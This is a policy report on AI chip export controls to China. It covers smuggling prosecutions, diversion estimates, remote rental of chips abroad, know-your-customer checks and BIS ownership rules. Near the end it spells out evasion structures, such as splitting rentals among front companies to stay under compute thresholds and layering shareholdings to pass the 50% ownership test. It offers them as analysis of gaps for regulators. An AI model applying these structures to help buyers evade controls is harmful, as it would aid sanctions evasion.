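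Universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were a small part of contracts worth millions and came through companies without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* describes similar purchases by two universities with deep links to the defence industry, though how they obtained the servers is unclear. The data company WireScreen found that between November 2025 and May 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for chips including the A100 and H100. Some of the suppliers were recently incorporated.

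These universities did not hide their purchases, which appear in records that a researcher in Washington can read. But an American seller several transactions earlier would have seen only the first intermediary. The records show who ended up with the chips, but not who diverted them or whether anyone did. Some of the older A100s may have been in China before the controls began.

Kondi found 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little more than the price of one server in the Thai order. The Super Micro indictment alleges diversion worth about 38 times the $13.4 million total in three weeks. Kondi counts only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and a careful smuggler would avoid mentioning them, so the report treats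 its totals as an undercount.

### Which question went unanswered

The cases can be sorted by what somebody failed to learn: where the chips were, who would benefit from them, or what they were for.

| Case | Sum or quantity | Basis | What was hidden | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted | Charges and one guilty plea | Customers in China behind Company-1 | Who, then where |
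| Shao's order through a Japanese company | More than 1,000 servers | Charges | Megaspeed as the real buyer | Who, then where |
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas | Unlawful exports | Where |
| Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges | Unauthorised exports to China | Where |
| Florida | More than $3.8 million in payments from China | Charges | Final destination | Where |
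| Thai order | About $170 million ordered | Charges | Intended destination behind Thai names | Who, then where |
| Chinese universities | 56 chips, $1.7 million | Purchase records | End users, from the original seller | Who and what for |

In the three cases that began with a false buyer, the lie about the customer made the lie about location possible. Company-1 could receive servers in Southeast Asia because Super Micro's records named it as the end user. Once the servers had left for China, a reliable location check would have exposed the scheme even if nobody knew who was behind Company-1. Either check might have been enough to catch the scheme, but only a check on the buyer could have stopped the sale.

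The Super Micro allegations also weaken the argument that bulky hardware is hard to smuggle. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Prosecutors now allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in the few weeks before the middle of that month. Weight does little to prevent diversion when a freight company moves the goods under an order the seller has approved. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

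Court records show much less about what the chips were for. Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers have ties to the Chinese military. But exporting these chips to China without a license is illegal whatever the customer does with them, so a prosecutor who can prove where the chips went has little need to prove how they were used.

None of these prosecutions resembles Northlight, whose chips never leave Lisbon. That may be because such arrangements are rare, but they are also much harder to detect, since the machines stay where the paperwork says they are and investigators have no missing servers to look for. Moving hardware leaves freight records and empty racks, and in the Super Micro case security cameras filmed two men preparing the replicas.

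## How many chips are diverted: the estimates and their limits

Researchers estimate the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. Using evidence from outside China, they add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers diverted, then increase the total to allow for cases nobody has found. Using evidence from inside China, they count the dealers who sell restricted chips and multiply by the number each one sells. Each method depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

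Few people can measure how many chips are diverted. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, count just six BIS export control officers across East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers could trace smuggled chips to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware, but nobody in China is doing anything similar.

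### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by how many 8-bit operations it can perform each second. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as about two and a half. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, so it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

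Epoch AI first lists the diversion alleged in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together about nine-tenths of the total.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may never have gone to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between zero and 50,000 were diverted. For Super Micro, where the evidence includes an indictment, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but the December indictment has since linked them, so some chips may have been counted twice.

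Epoch AI then reduces the total by about a fifth to allow for false or overstated reports, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become known. Its median estimate of that share is about 25%. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note gives the upper end as 60%.

The middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others add up to about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, and gets a median of 530,000.

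It bases a second estimate on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, for example, would sell 120,000 a year. The range for 2025 is wider, at 20 to 200 dealers, because fewer journalists were counting them.

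Epoch AI also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and adds the rest. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

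The published figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion cases. Averaging narrows the range, because an extreme value from one method is usually paired with an ordinary value from the other. This narrowing is fully justified only if the methods are independent. Several of the same cases inform both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

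### The share that nobody sees

Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, compares chip smuggling to an iceberg in his interview with Tavenner, and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. The total is the detected amount divided by the share detected. Starting from the 150,000 H100e in the rough calculation above, the results are:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
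| 80% | about 190,000 H100e |
| 50% | 300,000 H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

If investigators have seen 10% of the smuggling, the same evidence implies a total five times as large as if they have seen 50%. Those two totals are close to the ends of Epoch AI's published range, so better evidence about individual cases would narrow the range only a little unless it also showed how many cases investigators have missed.

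Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on rates for other hidden offences, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This is reasonable, and the Super Micro case is an example. But a rate well below 25% is also plausible. Tax authorities can demand records from the people they suspect, while BIS has little access to the companies that end up with the chips. Smugglers also have more money to spend. Grunewald and Fist estimate that they made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024.

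The alleged cases do not provide a firm minimum either. Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum, but Epoch AI points out that courts have yet to test most of the allegations and that some of the chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI is still almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, because it expects undetected smuggling to outweigh any exaggeration.

### Why the published figures differ

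CNAS has sharply raised its estimates. Its *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or possibly low thousands. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. By June 2025, their median for 2024 was about 140,000, eleven times the earlier figure, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

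The new estimate combines two diversion routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, working cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and passing on some of the chips. As a separate check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who gave stock figures, those selling servers had about 1,200 processors on average and those selling cards had about 400. Applied to every listing, those averages imply a stock of nearly 100,000 processors. They warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest sales probably never appear online, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

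ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, extends the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100e and added a simulated median of 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000. The 2025 median had been 240,000, but Zakaria raised it by 30% after news of the Super Micro indictment broke.

Epoch AI compares the medians in both units:

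| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing power. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS does, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. With this shift to newer chips, Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

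Tavenner cites an estimate of "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source, which is probably Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is closer, but it is in H100 equivalents (H100e). Tavenner's figure looks almost a third lower than Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, but the two agree if Tavenner's is a number of chips.

The similarity of these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer-counting method and some of its numbers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates probably share the error. ChinaTalk also estimated the total computing power available to China in two separate ways, by counting chips and by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs, and both gave about 2.8 million H100e. That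 agreement supports the total but provides little evidence of how much of it smugglers supplied.

### What the controls still hold back

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's total but only about 3% of the world's. Its figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from legal imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

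The argument that controls still work starts with how little computing power China can produce itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. A major reason is that American controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Smuggling parts would not close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

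In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It used satellite images to count the cooling units, calculated from them how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there. The resulting estimate was 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

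The comparison is better evidence for the controls on chip-making machines than for those on chip sales, because Huawei would probably fill its own data centre with its own chips however easy it was to smuggle Nvidia's. Colossus 2, a single American site, is 14 times Horinger's size and has about 1.1 million H100e. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China over two years would amount to a little over half of that.

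Legal trade could be much larger than smuggling. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so those exports would be four to five times Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

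China might not accept that many, though. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Some of China's shortage is therefore due to its own government's choice rather than American controls.

Grunewald and Fist think smuggling significantly undermines the controls, but they reject the argument that the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek proves the controls have failed. DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Chinese companies could legally import until October 2023. Its founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number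 of legally bought ones because, as ChinaTalk points out, Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

Prices give less reason to think the controls work, since an effective barrier should have raised them sharply. Grunewald and Fist found that reported prices in 2024 were not much higher than legal American ones, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to one and a half to two times what the server maker charges. A well-funded AI company could pay even double, so the controls seem to do more to limit how many chips smugglers can bring in than to deter companies from buying them.

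Smuggled chips may provide a third of China's computing power, but the barriers still keep out far more than gets through. In the diversion cases Epoch AI found, all the chips went through middlemen, which suggests that most diversion happens through sales that looked legitimate to somebody. The estimates don't show how much diversion better information would stop, because none of them separates sellers who were deceived from sellers who knowingly took part.

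## Compute used without moving a chip: what is known about rental and overseas subsidiaries

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A company in Shanghai can rent servers in Indonesia, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model. The chips stay in a country where the controls allow them, but the company gets computing power from chips it could not have bought.

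### Rentals that broke no rule

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several Chinese companies that use Nvidia chips through overseas data centres or cloud companies. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The next month Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, or $80,000 a chip. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

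American law allowed a data centre abroad to rent chips to a customer who would have needed a licence to buy them. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Some past rentals may still be disputed, because the November 2026 rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster call contestable.

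The law treats a Chinese company's subsidiaries differently depending on where they are. A subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to buy advanced chips since November 2023, although it could rent them without one. A subsidiary in California can buy them freely, because a sale inside the United States is not an export. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions American campuses built through subsidiaries as one way for restricted companies to use the chips, but gives figures only for rentals.

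Under the January 2026 rule, BIS now considers applications to send H200-class chips to China case by case, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for delivery to China than to a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia.

Rental may supply more computing power than smuggling does. In a December 2026 report summarised by Rogelberg, the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that share, and the Center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. If 60,000 chips are most of the 13%, Chinese companies must be renting at least 460,000 worldwide, or more than a million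 H100-equivalents at two and a half H100s per chip.

This calculation is rough because the report's range for ByteDance runs from 10,000 to 200,000 chips and Epoch AI's smuggling figure covers an earlier period. But the central figure for ByteDance alone, about 150,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That is nearly true for training a model, but Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, still require the hardware itself.

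The fault in these cases was in the rule, because BIS would have had no licence requirement to enforce even if it had known every tenant. Tan writes that the rentals were not "clandestine or illicit". However, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that China-linked users hid their identities behind intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions. Now that a tenant's nationality can make a rental unlawful, more tenants have a reason to do the same.

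### Conditions on chips sent to China

The January 2026 rule set conditions on remote use of the first chips it affected, those that BIS licenses for export to China itself. The exporter must list the intended remote users and confirm that nobody will give remote access to military users or companies on the Entity List. It must also get a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and send it to BIS.

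Two further conditions apply if the recipient rents out the chips. The exporter must verify that the recipient and its tenants will not transfer model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises it. They must also not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions cover the case in which a commercial company trains a model and hands it to a military laboratory, without the laboratory touching or renting a chip.

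An exporter in the United States would probably struggle to verify this. Model weights are files that a company can copy without leaving any trace with the chip seller. The exporter also relies on the recipient for the list of remote users, so most of the information comes from the party with the most reason to withhold it. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit them well inside China, where shell companies can hide the beneficiary and the line between commercial and military work is often unclear.

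### The November rule and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS has regulated rental at data centres outside China by attaching conditions to the chips. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as a single unit.

The rule also requires the owner or operator of a data centre to get a licence from BIS if it buys chips for permitted customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS says it will consider penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

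Blackwell chips exceed the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP each, which gives a minimum for how far the known rentals are above the new threshold:

| Tenant | Location | Chips | Total TPP | Position under the November rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 | More than 48 million | Over four times the threshold |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | More than 315 million | Over 26 times the threshold |
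| ByteDance | United States | About 60,000 (estimate) | More than 1.2 billion | Not covered |

Suppose that Northlight, the invented Portuguese company, really was independent and openly rented its 1,000 chips to the Shenzhen company. That would have been lawful before 19 November 2026. If the chips score close to 21,000 TPP each, the same rental now comes to about 21 million TPP and needs a licence. But if the Shenzhen company rents through a front in Lisbon, Northlight, like the reseller in the original example, has a customer whose papers are in order.

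The rule does not restrict access to data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS do so by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access to computing. The Act would not itself ban any rental, and BIS would first have to write regulations. Cloud providers in the United States and abroad would then have to verify that their customers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, and could face civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply.

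An earlier version of the bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House had passed the revised version by February 2026, but that version had not become law when Tan wrote in May. Tan argued for closing both routes together, because restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. The November rule restricts only foreign data centres.

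### What a cloud provider can learn about a tenant

A cloud provider knows where its chips are but may not know who benefits from them or what they are used for. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to establish who benefits. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to carry out such checks, modeled on those in banking. The requirement would have applied only above a threshold of computing power, so that ordinary customers would not be affected. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time.

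KYC checks reveal the customer's identity, owners and means of payment, but nothing about its code or data. A front company can pass them, just as it can pass a seller's checks. Tan adds that tenants can disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

A compute provisioning audit checks how much computing capacity a provider has supplied to each customer. An auditor could, for example, compare the provider's stock of chips with its contracts, bills and usage records. This would catch a provider that reported 400 chips for a Chinese tenant that was using 4,000. Avellar and Grunewald classify these audits as a check on end use, because the amount of capacity a customer uses can indicate its purpose. An office website, for instance, does not need thousands of advanced chips. They rate the method as moderately effective and relatively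 invasive, and say nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

The auditor does not need to see a customer's data or programs, but the records would show when a company began a large project and how big it was, which a competitor would like to know. The auditor also does not check who is behind the customer's name. If a front company in Lisbon rents 1,000 chips for a hidden buyer, the auditor will record 1,000 chips supplied to the Lisbon company, which is accurate but does not identify the buyer.

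Tenants can also divide their work among several providers. A company that wants 3,000 chips at 21,000 TPP each could have six front companies rent 500 apiece in unconnected data centres. Each rental would come to 10.5 million TPP, just under the threshold. Using the sites together for one training run might make them "linked" under the rule, but each operator would see only its own tenant.

Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted suggested that if a company could split a job across about ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower. A tenth of the November threshold is 1.2 million TPP, or about 57 chips at the January ceiling, and a university department or start-up might rent that many. To find front companies among these customers, providers might have to compare customers' payment details, login times and how they organise their computing. Most of the customers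 examined would be doing nothing wrong. Some of the experts thought the burden would be smaller, because well-chosen thresholds would apply mainly to expensive clusters far larger than ordinary research needs.

KYC checks and provisioning audits cannot show whether a customer is running a permitted program or a forbidden one. If a Chinese online shop rents 1,000 chips abroad under the exemption for recommender systems and then trains a language model on them, its name and the number of chips stay the same. It is also unclear how ByteDance uses the chips it rents in America. Rogelberg points out that ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, so some of those chips may not be serving Chinese AI laboratories.

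Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though Tan writes that they have the technical ability to do so. Attestation about workloads could in principle be less intrusive. A chip would sign a statement about the job it had run, much as remote attestation lets it sign a statement about its firmware. A statement that identified the program could expose trade secrets. One that covered only whether the job had exceeded a certain size would disclose little, but it would not distinguish a large recommender system from a language model. The experts in Tang and Tran's group saw narrow, privacy-preserving checks as a possibility for the future, and were more cautious about workload monitoring than about checking a chip's location.

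A regulator could avoid much of this by restricting which chips a customer may rent. Tan suggests restricting cloud access only for the processors that BIS already bars from export, since film streaming and file storage do not need them. A provider would then only have to establish who the customer was. However, some harmless uses, such as a recommender system that runs on advanced chips, would also need permission.

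In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A report could help answer either question, but only if the provider already suspected misuse, and its detail about the customer's work would depend on what the provider had seen.

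### Whether it is better to leave rental open

There is a serious case for preferring rented chips to smuggled ones. Cloud providers already meter use for billing and can cut a customer off, whereas a buyer of smuggled chips keeps them whatever the US government later decides. Tan argues that the United States could hold a cut-off in reserve until China's AI becomes more threatening, and would waste its leverage by acting early. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended export controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries.

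Tang and Tran warn that a ban could also lead companies that lose cloud access to try harder to buy hardware, including through smugglers. If they turned to smugglers, the government would be unable to find the chips of companies it could have identified as cloud tenants.

But a cut-off stops only future use. If a company trains a model for three months and copies the weights home, it keeps the model even if its contract is ended in the fourth month. Washington would also have to know which account to switch off and act through the provider. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so a data centre that loses a large tenant loses years of income. The United States has some influence because it can threaten the data centre's future supply of chips, but this is slower than switching off an account.

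Some opponents of restrictions argue that the amounts are too small to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one, so the argument is reasonable in that case. It is much weaker for Tencent's 15,000 chips or the 60,000 that ByteDance may be renting.

Leaving rental open may also help American intelligence agencies, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is stronger for data centres in the United States than for those in Malaysia or Japan, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States for that reason. The November rule may push some of them towards American data centres. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), which calls for more oversight of the cloud, warns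 that they would still get the computing power there. But the government would have a better chance of identifying them and cutting them off.

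## Can sellers find out who owns a buyer? Field experiments and ownership rules

Identifying a customer that buys or rents chips usually means finding out who owns it. Many front companies begin with a corporate service provider, a business that sets up companies and sells them to clients, often online and within days. If the provider never asks who the client is, investigators may be unable to find the owner later. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe these providers as the main point where the rules on traceable companies either work or fail. The researchers tested the providers by posing as clients.

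### An experiment with fictitious clients

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They require that the authorities can trace a shell company to its beneficial owner. For the experiment described in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), the researchers searched the web for firms that form companies and found 3,773, nearly half of them in the United States. In 2010 and 2011 they sent these firms 7,146 enquiries from 21 fictitious consultants, each with a common male name from his supposed country. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need.

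The researchers randomly varied the client's nationality and a few sentences of the email, so that some clients looked much riskier than others. They sorted the replies by the identification each provider required. A fully compliant provider required an authenticated copy of a government photo identity document, usually a passport. A partially compliant one accepted an ordinary copy, and a non-compliant one would form the company without any identification. Ten years later the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 enquiries.

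| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Authenticated identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Among providers that replied, 22% asked for no identification in the first round and about a quarter in the second. A client would have needed about 11 enquiries on average to find such a provider in the first round and 10 in the second. The two groups of providers were different, so the small decline in identification checks may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of improvement over a decade in which many governments tightened their ownership rules.

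The worst results came from rich countries. To be offered a company without identification in the first round, a client needed more than 25 enquiries in offshore financial centres, 12 in developing countries and about ten in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. American providers seldom replied, but of the 660 that did, 274 made such an offer. Findley and colleagues call the relationship between the strictness of written law and compliance relatively strong, but strictness explained only about a sixth of the variation in compliance across jurisdictions.

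Providers also paid little attention to warning signs. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, report that offering to pay a premium reduced compliance. Emails that suggested a risk of corruption got fewer replies and less compliance, though compliance may have fallen partly because careful providers stopped answering. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall, but Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that it influenced firms in tax havens.

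### How far the results apply to chip sales

Large chip suppliers probably do better than this. Shell companies are cheap, and in many countries nobody regulates the firms that sell them. A server builder handles orders worth millions, employs compliance staff and can be prosecuted in the US if it knowingly breaks the rules. But many end customers buy from small resellers abroad, which may resemble the company-formation firms more than they resemble Nvidia. Researchers could test those resellers the same way, by sending enquiries from invented buyers with different warning signs.

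A suspicious buyer can keep asking resellers until one agrees, just as a rejected front company can reapply under a new name. A high average standard among resellers therefore protects less than it appears to, unless resellers that refuse an order also report it.

The experiment's standard was also easy to meet, because a provider could pass by asking for a passport. Northlight's Portuguese director has a genuine passport and would willingly have sent a copy. A seller who met the researchers' standard for full compliance would have identified the director correctly but learned nothing about Northlight's connection to Shenzhen.

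### What an enhanced check collects

Exporters' ordinary know-your-customer checks consist mostly of gathering documents, such as a company's address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some exporters also compare them with the local business register. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough version for cases that BIS defines as high-risk. The exporter would also collect:

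- the names of parent companies and beneficial owners, with the percentage each holds
- the names of directors, senior executives and large shareholders
- the intended use of the chips and the addresses where they will run
- a signed statement that the chips are not for military use or weapons of mass destruction.

To trace ownership, the exporter looks up the customer's shareholders. If one of them is a company, it looks up that company's shareholders too, and so on until it reaches people, a government or a company with no dominant owner. It compares every name with the government's blacklists. The search fails if it reaches a register that does not publish shareholders, or a person who secretly holds shares for somebody else.

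Commercial platforms such as WireScreen's can automate much of the search, but an out-of-date or incomplete database will miss a recent change of owner. Avellar and Grunewald rate the enhanced check as moderately effective, meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get round it. The rating is their own judgement, since nobody has tested the check the way Findley and colleagues tested company providers.

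They would also have accredited auditors confirm that exporters had carried out the checks. BIS could match the auditors' reports against licences and shipping records to find large customers with no report. This would catch exporters who skipped the checks, but it would not help those who did them properly and were deceived.

A check before a sale describes the customer only on the day of the check. Suppose Northlight is independent when its reseller checks it in March, but in June the director sells the company to the Shenzhen firm, or keeps the company and sells 60 of its 125 servers to a trader. Repeating the ownership check every year might reveal the sale of the company, but finding the missing servers would require checking the machines themselves. C4ADS (2026) therefore calls for checks on end users after the sale, and for companies to treat compliance as an ongoing obligation.

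### The Affiliates Rule and its 50% test

Even a complete ownership chart is useful only if the law says which owners matter. According to the law firm Fenwick, BIS's blacklists have traditionally applied only to the companies named on them, not their subsidiaries. A blacklisted company could therefore set up a subsidiary under a new name, and sellers could lawfully supply it unless it was acting as a front for its parent. BIS says selling to a front would probably break the rules.

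In September 2025 BIS tried to close this route with the Affiliates Rule, which puts a foreign company under the same restrictions as its blacklisted owners if blacklisted parties together own at least 50% of it. According to the compliance-data company Kharon, these parties are companies and people on the Entity List, those on a separate list of military end users, and some of those under Treasury sanctions. The test measures ownership, not control, so the rule would not cover a business that a blacklisted company runs through a 30% stake and a friendly board. BIS does treat a large minority stake or overlapping boards as a red flag.

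The rule also reverses the default that a seller with no red flag can take the customer's word. An exporter that knows a blacklisted party owns part of a customer must find out how much. If it cannot, it needs a licence to go ahead, unless an exception applies.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks in which China agreed to suspend its latest restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Shortly before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, so as of December 2026 a new subsidiary of a blacklisted company does not automatically share its parent's restrictions.

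### A holding that stays just under 50%

If the rule returns, owners can arrange their shares to avoid it. The calculation starts again at each level of ownership. In an example from Kharon, two blacklisted companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, which counts as restricted because their shares add up to 50%. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is restricted too, even though the two blacklisted companies have an economic interest of only 25% in it.

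The same method can miss a much larger interest. Suppose two blacklisted companies, A and B, own 35% and 14% of a holding company in Singapore, and unconnected investors own the rest. The holding company owns 51% of Northlight, and A owns the other 49% directly.

| Company | Share that counts towards the test | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore holding company | 35% + 14% = 49% | No |
| Northlight | 49%, from A's direct stake | No |

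The holding company is not restricted, so its 51% of Northlight does not count. But A and B together own 49% of the holding company, which gives them an indirect interest of about 25% in Northlight. With A's direct stake, they hold about 74% of Northlight's value, but Northlight still passes.

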